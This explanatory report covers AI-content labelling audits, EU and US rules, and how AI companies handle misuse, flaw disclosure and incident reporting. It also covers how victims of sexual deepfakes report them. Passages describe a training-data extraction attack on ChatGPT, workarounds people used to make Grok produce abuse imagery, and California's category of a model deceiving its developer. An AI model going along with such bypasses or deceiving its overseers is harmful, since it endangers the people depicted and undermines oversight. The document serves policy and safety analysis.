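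YouTube's distinction is sensible because a classifier's result is a probability. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI pictures and 2% of real photographs. A flag then multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by 45. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the picture is AI-made rises to about 98%. If only one picture in 100 is AI-made, the odds rise from 1:99 to 45:99, a probability of about 31%. The same flag could therefore be strong evidence in a dispute where other facts already point to a fake, but poor evidence in a routine scan of everyone's uploads.

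Detection errors can hurt people. An abuser can dismiss a genuine recording of abuse as fake if a classifier flags it as AI-generated, and a person depicted in a fake that the classifier misses may find it harder to convince a school or an employer that it isn't real. An illustrator may lose customers if a platform wrongly labels their work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal such a mistake.

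People can't reliably tell whether content is AI-generated by looking at it. Three researchers with long experience of AI content annotated posts for Rijsbosch and colleagues, and often needed considerable effort to find clear signs of AI. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the researchers had found no clear signs or could not decide. A classifier's flag justifies a closer look, but it shouldn't be the only reason for punishing someone or rejecting their evidence.

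### How often platforms label AI content

Marks in a file help ordinary viewers only if platforms look for them and display the result. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items that it made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

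Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test on 21 September 2026. They used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them to platforms, and checked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
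|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's labelling has probably improved, although the two audits used different mixes of tools and the September samples are tiny. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. That result would be very unlikely at its March rate.

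The results also depended on the combination of tool and platform. IPTC notes that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September, YouTube failed to label an OpenAI video and TikTok failed to label both OpenAI files, although these files all carried machine-readable marks. All four platforms labelled every file from Gemini. YouTube even labelled a video from the generator Luma whose only mark was a visible logo, perhaps because YouTube's new detection system recognised it.

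An output is easier to recognise when the file is unaltered and comes straight from a well-known tool. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the posts found with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 48%. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

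The posters may have used tools that add no marks, or removed the marks on purpose. A mark can also disappear unintentionally when someone saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another. The AI Incident Database describes a Washington Post test in which reporters posted one Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. None kept the credentials, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that AI had made the video.

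### What labels do to belief and sharing

Experiments on labels have had mixed results. In several of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, labels helped people recognise AI content and countered misinformation. In others, labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI content and increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), one of the reviewed studies, found that deepfake videos influenced people despite transparency warnings.

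These findings are compatible because an AI label describes how content was made, not whether its message is true. A charity may illustrate an accurate report with an AI picture, and a liar may use a real photograph from another war. A platform could label content as misleading instead, but someone would have to check the claim first. The increase in belief in unlabelled content is especially worrying while so few deepfakes are labelled. If only a third carry a label, viewers who come to rely on labels will see two unlabelled deepfakes for every labelled one.

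The evidence on sharing is less direct. Two of the reviewed studies, both from 2026, found that content with an AI label can get less engagement, which includes likes and comments as well as shares. Lower engagement may slow the spread of a deceptive video, but it also gives creators a reason not to declare their use of AI.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes marking a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and professionals that use such systems, to disclose deepfakes visibly. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For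 evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

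The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted, sets out a voluntary way to comply. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed it, and the European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among those that accepted its rules for providers. Under the code, providers must

- mark most outputs in at least two machine-readable ways, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark. One method is enough for free-form text, and texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no watermark;
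- offer a detector, in principle free of charge;
- by 2 February 2027, make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn.

The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets its criteria for signed metadata. Tools that detect AI content after someone has stripped its marks remain optional because, according to Paul, Weiss, they don't yet meet the Act's quality requirements.

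Article 50 leaves two large gaps. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label deepfakes, which exempts many social media users. The article also places no duties on the platforms that spread AI content, only on those who make it. AI companies that sign the code promise to keep existing metadata when a user feeds a marked file into their systems, but much of the metadata loss that auditors found happened on platforms. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not make them compulsory.

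### Tracing the tool, and why sexual images need more than a mark

A mark can help a harmed person find out which tool made an image or video. The Sora video in the Washington Post test carried the words "Issued by OpenAI", and victims of synthetic NCII usually lack such a link to a developer. But they need a copy that still carries the mark, and the operator of a nudify tool has little reason to add a mark in the first place. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can often switch marking off.

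*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes hiding information about the user in each output so that investigators can trace whoever misuses it. This would help most when an unidentified abuser has used a mainstream service. The scheme would also attach a hidden identity to every lawful picture, including a dissident's cartoon, so its risks would depend largely on who could read that information.

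A reliable mark could prove to the classmate's school that the nude picture of her is fake. This would help somewhat if people believe the picture is real, but it would not undo the humiliation or stop the picture from spreading.

The European Union has gone beyond labelling for such images. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans companies from supplying AI systems intended to make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers general tools that can readily produce such images without significant technical modification, if the supplier lacks adequate safeguards.

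## Handling misuse, flaws and incidents at the AI company

Even good checks will let some abusive requests through. The company that runs the service can then look for the people responsible, pass evidence to the authorities and fix the weakness they used. It must also handle flaws that outsiders find and incidents that the law requires it to report.

### From a flagged account to a repaired service

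Handling misuse starts with looking for patterns across an account's requests. If a classifier's errors are unrelated, counting flags per account separates abusers from other users much better than judging each request alone. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and catches 95% of abusive ones. Someone who sends 100 legitimate requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. Someone who sends ten abusive requests will almost certainly get at least five. However, errors are often related. For example, a photographer who edits swimwear catalogues may be wrongly flagged every day.

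For that reason, a person should look at the account before the company imposes a serious penalty. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes staff reviewing material only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers can also follow links between accounts. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts led to a cluster of accounts promoting a fake think tank, and the company banned them together.

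Penalties usually rise with the seriousness of the abuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it may warn users, change their prompts or restrict their accounts, and ban them for severe or repeated abuse. OpenAI bans users immediately for CSAM. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the person's account if this happens several times.

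Before deleting anything, the company needs to preserve the uploaded photograph, the prompts, the outputs and the connection records. In a lawsuit that Techdirt describes, a girl from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her, taken when she was 11. The suit alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for address information that would have helped identify him. US law requires a company to keep the contents of a child-safety report for a year, but it is not clear that this duty covers files the company left out of the report.

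Whether the company must then tell anyone depends on the harm. US companies must report CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit whose CyberTipline passes reports to police. If the classmate in the earlier example is 16 and her picture meets the legal definition, the company must report it. If she is 19, no equivalent federal duty applies, and the company may ban the student who made the picture without reporting it.

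The company must also make difficult decisions about when to report threats of violence to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government that reviewers did not refer the account to police because they had not seen credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria are too loose or still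 too strict without knowing how many cases staff reviewed and how many referrals proved justified.

Banning an abuser doesn't stop others from exploiting the same weakness. Engineers need to reproduce the abuse, change the classifier or the model, and then repeat the original attempts and variations on them. They should also rerun harmless requests to check whether the fix blocks too much. Fixes also need to be quick. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM with Grok, and both still worked when CIR published its analysis.

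A repair can pass a small test and still fail in use. If 50 attempts with the original bypass method all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an abuser who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing is hardest for CSAM because, as OpenAI notes, US law forbids trying to produce it even as a safety test. Companies must rely on lawful substitutes or on tests of the classifier, unless lawmakers create an exception like the one OpenAI supports in New York.

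### How many accounts, and how many reports

Companies publish some figures on this work, but they count different things.

| Company | Period | Accounts banned or suspended | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 15,079 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | No total published | 126,597 |
| xAI | 2026, up to a July court filing | 52,222 | 73,604 |

Anthropic (2026) counts bans for every kind of policy breach, including use from countries where it does not offer Claude. Bans rose almost eightfold from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Without a breakdown by reason, readers can infer little about harmful outputs from this increase. It could result from a campaign against accounts from unsupported countries, without any change in abuse.

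About 84% of Anthropic's child-safety reports came from hash matching, which finds copies of known images. These were files that users uploaded, not pictures that Claude made. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other conduct such as grooming.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total 69% higher than the 75,027 reports the company made in the first half of 2025. More abuse, more users or better detection could each explain the difference. There are probably fewer offenders than reports, because one user or one picture can lead to several reports and OpenAI files supplementary reports in the most serious cases.

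xAI's figures come from a lawsuit in which the company is suing one of its own users, who it says made CSAM with Grok. It attributes at least 244 arrests to its reports, or about one for every 300. That ratio is not a success rate, because many reports may concern the same person and investigations can take months. xAI also had a reason to present its enforcement favourably, since victims were suing it over Grok's images.

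### What the 1.5 million AI-linked reports were

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 and linked 1.5 million of them to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of the increase had nothing to do with what users did, so it doesn't show a comparable rise in AI-made abuse imagery.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the reports as follows. Apart from Amazon's, the figures are minimums.

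| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | About 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
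| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |

Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web for CSAM before training its models on them. It reported suspected matches automatically and had people review them only later. Of 1,098,047 reports, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. Almost three quarters of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports were therefore neither AI-made nor CSAM.

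Companies filing a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline could tick a single box marked "Generative AI", whether they had found an old abuse photograph in a training set or caught a user generating a new image. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, described the resulting confusion in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those involved AI-generated material. The press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence of a surge. Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace the box with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system but that companies decide how much detail to provide, and that Amazon had not included the files or their hashes.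 Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable.

None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Among the other reports, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 about offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM, the sum of the three categories of user conduct in the table above. This is the best available figure for user misuse, but it does not show how many reports police could act on. NCMEC names 12 companies for which more than half of reports lacked enough information to locate the offence. Four of them supply AI services: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI had improved by early 2026.

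The number of unclear reports is uncertain. NCMEC's categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves roughly 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which draws on an index by the child-safety institute Childlight, puts the unclear reports at more than 200,000 instead of 133,000, which would close most of the gap.

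Companies also rarely identify AI-made files when they report them. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, whereas NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Police need to know which files are AI-made to judge whether they are looking for a child who is being abused now, although an AI-made picture may also show a real child. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of such material, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child.

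### Acting on the account instead of the picture

If a few people produce much of the abuse, removing their accounts should prevent more harm than refusing their requests one by one. In the extreme case alleged in Wyoming, a filter would have had to work correctly more than 7,000 times, while a ban after the first few images could have prevented nearly all the others on that service.

CIR's one-hour sample of Grok requests offers some support for this approach. Its analysts found that prolific posters were responsible for "substantive proportions" of the abuse, but did not give a percentage. The 20 busiest accounts, for example, would account for about a quarter of the 1,625 requests if they had sent 20 each, but only 6% if they had sent five each. CIR's keyword search was also more likely to catch people who paste the same phrase repeatedly, and one hour is too short to separate habitual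 abusers from people who joined in once.

The ages of the accounts are more informative. Six of the 20 most active had joined in 2025, and the others were older. Most had not been created for the January surge, so if they had been banned, their owners would have lost an established account and perhaps its followers. CIR recommends extra checks on new accounts that send many sexualised requests, and clear penalties for repeat offenders. This is reasonable even without a reliable percentage, because limits on very active accounts do not affect most users. But it cannot replace filtering, because a student who makes a single picture of a classmate harms her without ever becoming a prolific poster.

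Bans are also limited because people come back with new accounts. After police named the Tumbler Ridge attacker, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. A company can compare payment details, devices and phone numbers, but users can change each of these, and each check requires keeping more information about every user.

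Shared access makes it harder to know whom to ban. A family may use one login, and a developer can build an app on a company's model and send the requests of thousands of users through a single account. Banning the developer over one abuser would cut off all the other users, but ignoring the abuse would let people use the app to get around the rules. OpenAI warns the developer first and bans the app if a pattern of abuse persists. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to link every upload to a user and to send an identifier with each request. This helps the company identify the user responsible, but a developer who wants abusers as customers has little reason to cooperate.

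Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about illness, sex and violent thoughts, and many will not expect a stranger to read the conversation. A novelist or an abuse survivor may write things that resemble a threat or a crime. A mistaken report to police can bring officers to someone's home, which is more serious than the inconvenience of a mistaken ban that an appeal may fix. Companies can reduce these risks by limiting who may read flagged conversations, deleting unflagged ones on schedule and requiring stronger evidence for a police report than for a ban.

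These measures don't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer has no account to close, no prompts to review and no records to preserve. A banned user who learns to install such a model can continue the misuse without the developer knowing.

### When an outsider finds the flaw

Researchers and ordinary users find some weaknesses by chance. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it stop and output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Software security has long had procedures for reporting and disclosing flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs its own, because many companies have no clear way to receive reports of flaws that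 are not conventional security holes.

They propose a standard report that identifies the system and version, gives the time of the test, describes the behaviour and explains how to reproduce it. It also states which policy the behaviour breaches, who could be harmed and how severe and common the problem seems to be. Suppose a tester finds wording that makes an image service undress the person in an uploaded photograph. A useful report would include the exact prompts, a photograph of a consenting adult and the result of repeated trials, such as 14 successes in 20 attempts. With only a screenshot, the company could not tell whether the flaw was repeatable or check whether its fix worked.

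Testers also need protection, since their work can look like abuse. A company's automated system may ban someone who sends 20 undressing requests to demonstrate a flaw, and its terms of service may give it grounds to sue. Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as avoiding harm to real users and not exposing private data. But a company can't authorise anyone to create CSAM, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose models have the same flaw.

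The same flaw often affects several companies. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others, and hundreds of apps may use the same model. A tester who reports the problem to a single developer leaves the others exposed, but contacting all of them takes time and increases the risk of a leak. Longpre and colleagues propose a coordination centre that would receive the report, work out who is affected, pass it on and agree a date for publication. Early publication helps abusers, but if publication must wait until every company is ready, the slowest one can stop the public from learning about the flaw. For open-weight models, coordination cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

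Current practice is narrower than the proposal. Anthropic, for example, has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and runs private bug bounties, which pay invited testers for finding flaws in its models and systems. An uninvited person who finds a way to make humiliating pictures may not know whether that counts as a security vulnerability.

### Which incidents companies must report to governments

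Flaw disclosure is mostly voluntary. The European Union and California require companies to report some incidents, and they set the threshold high.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
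| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider must report sooner if it has established a likely link to its system. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, policing and medical devices. The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines of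 2 to 15 days for reports required "without undue delay", including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks;
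- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most of the harms to individuals in the earlier examples fall below these thresholds. SB 53 does not require a report for the classmate's fake nude, a cloned voice used to empty someone's savings account, or a chatbot's false claim that a named man is a criminal. Even the millions of sexualised images that Grok posted in January fit none of California's four categories.

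The European wording could cover more of these harms. Serious harm to health can include mental health, and a sexual deepfake or a false accusation could breach obligations that protect privacy. But an ordinary image generator or chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. Article 55 would apply only if the underlying model were powerful enough, and a company may use a smaller, separate model for pictures. In its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission also interpreted the fundamental-rights clause as covering significant interference on a large scale, which would exclude most cases with a single victim. Other laws may still give these people a remedy, but no government receives the incident reports it would need to notice that the same service keeps harming people in the same way.

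### What incident databases can count

Voluntary databases partly fill this gap. Anyone can submit a published account to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories about AI incidents. A company planning a voice-cloning product can use either one to look up how fraudsters used earlier products, and a regulator can check whether a failure has occurred before.

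Incident databases cannot show how common a harm is. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm, more journalists covering AI or more volunteers submitting articles. An entry may also cover anything from one false court citation to a whole wave of abuse, so the number of entries does not show how many people were harmed. The databases also do not record how many times people used a system without incident, which is needed to calculate a rate.

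Harms that victims keep private are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. Riya, the student in Bangladesh, avoided filing a complaint partly because she feared press attention, and a database built on press reports would have no record of her case unless someone exposed it. A confidential form could collect such cases without names, but staff would need a way to verify a report without asking the victim to send the picture to another stranger.

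## Giving harmed people a way to report

The shame that keeps cases like Riya's out of incident databases also stops many victims from asking a platform to remove a picture. Those who do ask often face a slow and confusing process.

### How many victims report

The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 22.6% had experienced such abuse as adults, meaning that someone had taken, digitally altered, stolen or shared a sexual image of them without permission, or had threatened to share one. The survey asked these victims what they did about their most significant experience.

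| What victims did | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine | 38.8% |
| Told someone but did not report it | 14.3% |
| Neither told anyone nor reported it | 30.9% |
| Preferred not to say | 15.9% |

The first row combines several kinds of report, so the share who reported to a platform is at most 38.8%. Some of the other victims had nothing to report to a platform, for example because a partner had taken a picture but never posted it. Problems with reporting forms therefore don't explain every case in which a victim didn't report.

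In a survey by Umbach and colleagues, 36.3% of people who reported abuse wanted the images taken down, the most common reason for reporting. But 32.5% wanted the perpetrator punished, 27.0% wanted emotional support and 20.1% wanted someone to recognise what had happened to them. A form that offers only removal does not address these other aims. For every action the survey listed, more of the people who tried it found it unhelpful than helpful. The researchers, whose lead author works at Google, conclude that existing tools are under-used or unhelpful. The survey predates the Take It Down Act, and most of the abuse it covers did not involve AI.

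### Two studies of the reporting process

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025. The interviews averaged 106 minutes, and a consultant trained in crisis counselling joined each one. The researchers recruited participants through Instagram advertisements, university mailing lists, an advocacy organisation and social media accounts that victims follow.

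All 13 people interviewed had at least started a report, so the study leaves out people who never tried. The researchers also sought people who had dealt with several platforms, which probably favoured long and difficult cases. Some incidents were more than ten years old, and all the interviews took place before platforms had to comply with the Take It Down Act. The study is therefore good evidence of how reporting can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

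Between February and May 2026, the Harvard-linked researchers Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. Their paper, *Mapping the Burden*, records what each platform asks and promises, but they could not measure how quickly it removes images in real cases. The screenshots that carry a date are from 18 May, the day before the Act's removal duty took effect, so some forms may have changed since.

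### From finding the picture to reporting it again

The classmate in the earlier example may hear about the fake from a friend, but she usually has to find it herself before she can report it. Some of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had searched through dozens of pages of other victims' images to find their own. Harlan and colleagues warn that repeated searches can also make a picture more prominent in search results and recommendations. If an abusive partner has put spyware on the victim's phone, the searches may alert him.

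She then needs the link, the account name, the date and perhaps a screenshot as evidence. If she is under 18, saving the picture could itself count as possessing CSAM, so it is safer to record only the link and the account. Victims can also lose the ability to report by protecting themselves. One interviewee repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her nude photographs, and Reddit then prevented her from reporting him. On Discord, she deleted messages she could not bear to see and could no longer report them.

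Finding the right form can be hard because many platforms have more than one. Facebook and Instagram do not explain whether their general reporting menu or their special form for intimate images gets a faster review. Snapchat asks people to use both its app and its web form.

The person reporting then chooses a category from the menu. Harlan and colleagues recorded the categories and what each platform told people about the picture while they waited.

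| Platform | Where a victim can report NCII in the menu | What happens to the picture during review |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | "Adult content", then "My nude images have been shared" | Not stated |
| Instagram | "Nudity or sexual activity", then "Threatening to share or sharing nude images" | Not stated |
| Snapchat | "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" | No action until Snapchat has reviewed it |
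| TikTok | "Sexual content" or "Violence or abuse" | Hidden from the reporter only |
| Reddit | "Non-consensual intimate media" or "US Take It Down Act" | Not stated |
| X | "Private or Non-Consensual Content", then an option for the Take It Down Act | Hidden from the reporter only |
| Google Search | "It shows a sexual image of me" | Not stated |

Reddit's labels are the clearest. Snapchat's wording suggests that a real nude has leaked, which may confuse someone whose picture is fake. TikTok also has a category called "Misinformation or AI-generated content", which sounds right for a deepfake but is meant for misleading content that could endanger people or disrupt civic processes.

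Abuse often fits several reporting categories. Qiwei and colleagues describe a case in which someone stole a person's erotic photographs, impersonated them on Instagram and used a private website to solicit sex from their followers. The victim had to choose between impersonation, harassment and sexual content in Instagram's reporting menu. They searched online for the choice most likely to get a response, and worried that using different labels in different reports would count against them.

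A text box lets people explain such cases, but writing about them can be painful. Snapchat asks for as much detail as possible, although it marks the comment as optional in its app. X also asks for details on its Take It Down form, and Google invites "helpful context". Harlan and colleagues want platforms to tell people whether a person or a program will read what they write. Otherwise, a victim may relive the abuse to write an account that nobody uses.

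Next, the victim must show that she is entitled to complain. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a typical notice page under the new law, calls for a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and contact details. It does not list an identity document, which makes reporting easier for victims but also for people who want to take down someone else's lawful picture.

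Before the Act, many American victims relied on copyright law, which let them demand removal if they owned the copyright in the picture. This was little help when someone else had taken the photograph, and the person shown in an AI fake may have no copyright in it either. A copyright complaint can also reveal the victim's name to the abuser. One interviewee who had used the procedure suggested replacing the claim of ownership with a signed statement that the victim was in the picture and had not agreed to its publication. Under her proposal, the person who posted the picture could still respond.

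None of the seven platforms gave people a clear timeline or a way to ask follow-up questions after they submitted a report. X promised to notify people after "a few days", and Meta promised a review "as quickly as possible". Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, in which more than half of the people who reported intimate image abuse received no response. Tumblr took two weeks to act on a report from one of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed. By then, other users had downloaded and reposted her photograph many times.

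Some responses to reports made matters worse. One teenager reported a Discord user who had offered her money for sexual pictures, and the server's moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". When she later reported abuse to Reddit, she left out details because she feared it would ban her too.

If the picture appears on another site, she has to start again with a different form and different rules. Google required one interviewee to submit screenshots of their own nude photographs, while Reddit does not accept screenshots as evidence from people without an account. The same interviewee completed Google's form four to six times, about every two or three days, because websites kept reposting the pictures. Interviewees said they spent between several hours and two to three years reporting before they could stop, and two were still doing it. Even those who had stopped could not be sure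 that every copy was gone.

### What a better form would do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act's removal duty. In May 2026 it published guidance that is a useful benchmark for report forms, although much of it is advice on how to comply rather than legal requirements.

The FTC recommends that platforms let people report directly from the picture, so they don't have to copy a link, and give people without an account an easy way to report. A victim may have left the platform for her own safety or never joined it. All seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues tested had some way to report without an account, but several steered people away from it. Google, for instance, encouraged people to sign in "for faster, more accurate help". Platforms need a way to contact the reporter, but an email address is enough.

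A form should also accept many links at once. If the classmate's picture appears in four posts on each of five sites, she has to fill out 20 forms if each accepts one link, but five if each accepts several. The platform should decide on each link separately, so one broken link doesn't invalidate the whole report. Under the Act, people don't have to report identical copies on the same platform, but they may still need to report edited versions.

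A shared form could reduce the five reports to one. Qiwei and colleagues compare this to the common application that American students send to many universities. StopNCII, a service that lets participating platforms block copies of a picture, already spares victims some repeat reporting. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (Falduti and Radu, 2025) tests a chatbot that asks short questions about the abuse and drafts one report for both platforms and police. Three legal and police experts thought the draft contained enough information to start a case. No victims took part, so the pilot cannot show whether the chatbot makes reporting less distressing. It also does not show whether platforms would act on the chatbot's reports.

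Each report should have a tracking number. The *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, from the FTC's chairman to platforms, explains that the number lets the victim, the platform and law enforcement confirm that they are discussing the same picture and request. It also helps to prove when the 48-hour period began. If the platform misses the deadline, the victim can complain to the FTC, which also accepts complaints about missing or broken request forms. The FTC also wants platforms to tell victims the outcome, including the reason if a picture stays up. Even bad news is useful, because it lets the victim add information or turn to someone else. One interviewee appreciated Google's updates for this reason, although some reported that a page was still up.

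Letting a representative report spares the victim from having to keep looking at the picture. The Act permits this if the victim has authorised the representative. A platform needs some proof of authorisation, since an abuser could pose as a representative to learn what the victim has reported. But the proof should be simple, and a teenager should not need a parent's signature. Some of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had chosen to report to platforms because they could do it without telling strict parents.

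Many interviewees also wanted to speak to a person. Platforms responded faster when lawyers intervened, but few victims could afford a lawyer. Helplines such as the one run by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American charity, can explain the options and contact platforms. Harlan and colleagues found that only four of the seven platforms referred people to this organisation, and X listed no support services. They argue that independent helpers are better placed to help than platform employees, because a platform has its own interest in how it interprets the rules.

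Victims who can't find free help may pay for poor services. In October the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

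The most contested choice is whether to hide a reported picture from everyone while the platform reviews it. TikTok and X hide it only from the person who reported it, so the people she most wants to keep it from can still see it. Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms remove reported pictures before reviewing them and let the people who posted them appeal.

Whether this does more good than harm depends on how many reports are right. Let *v* be the share of reports that are valid, *a* the harm from leaving an abusive picture visible for an hour, and *b* the harm from hiding a lawful one for an hour. Hiding every reported picture does less harm than leaving them all up if

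*va* > (1 − *v*)*b*.

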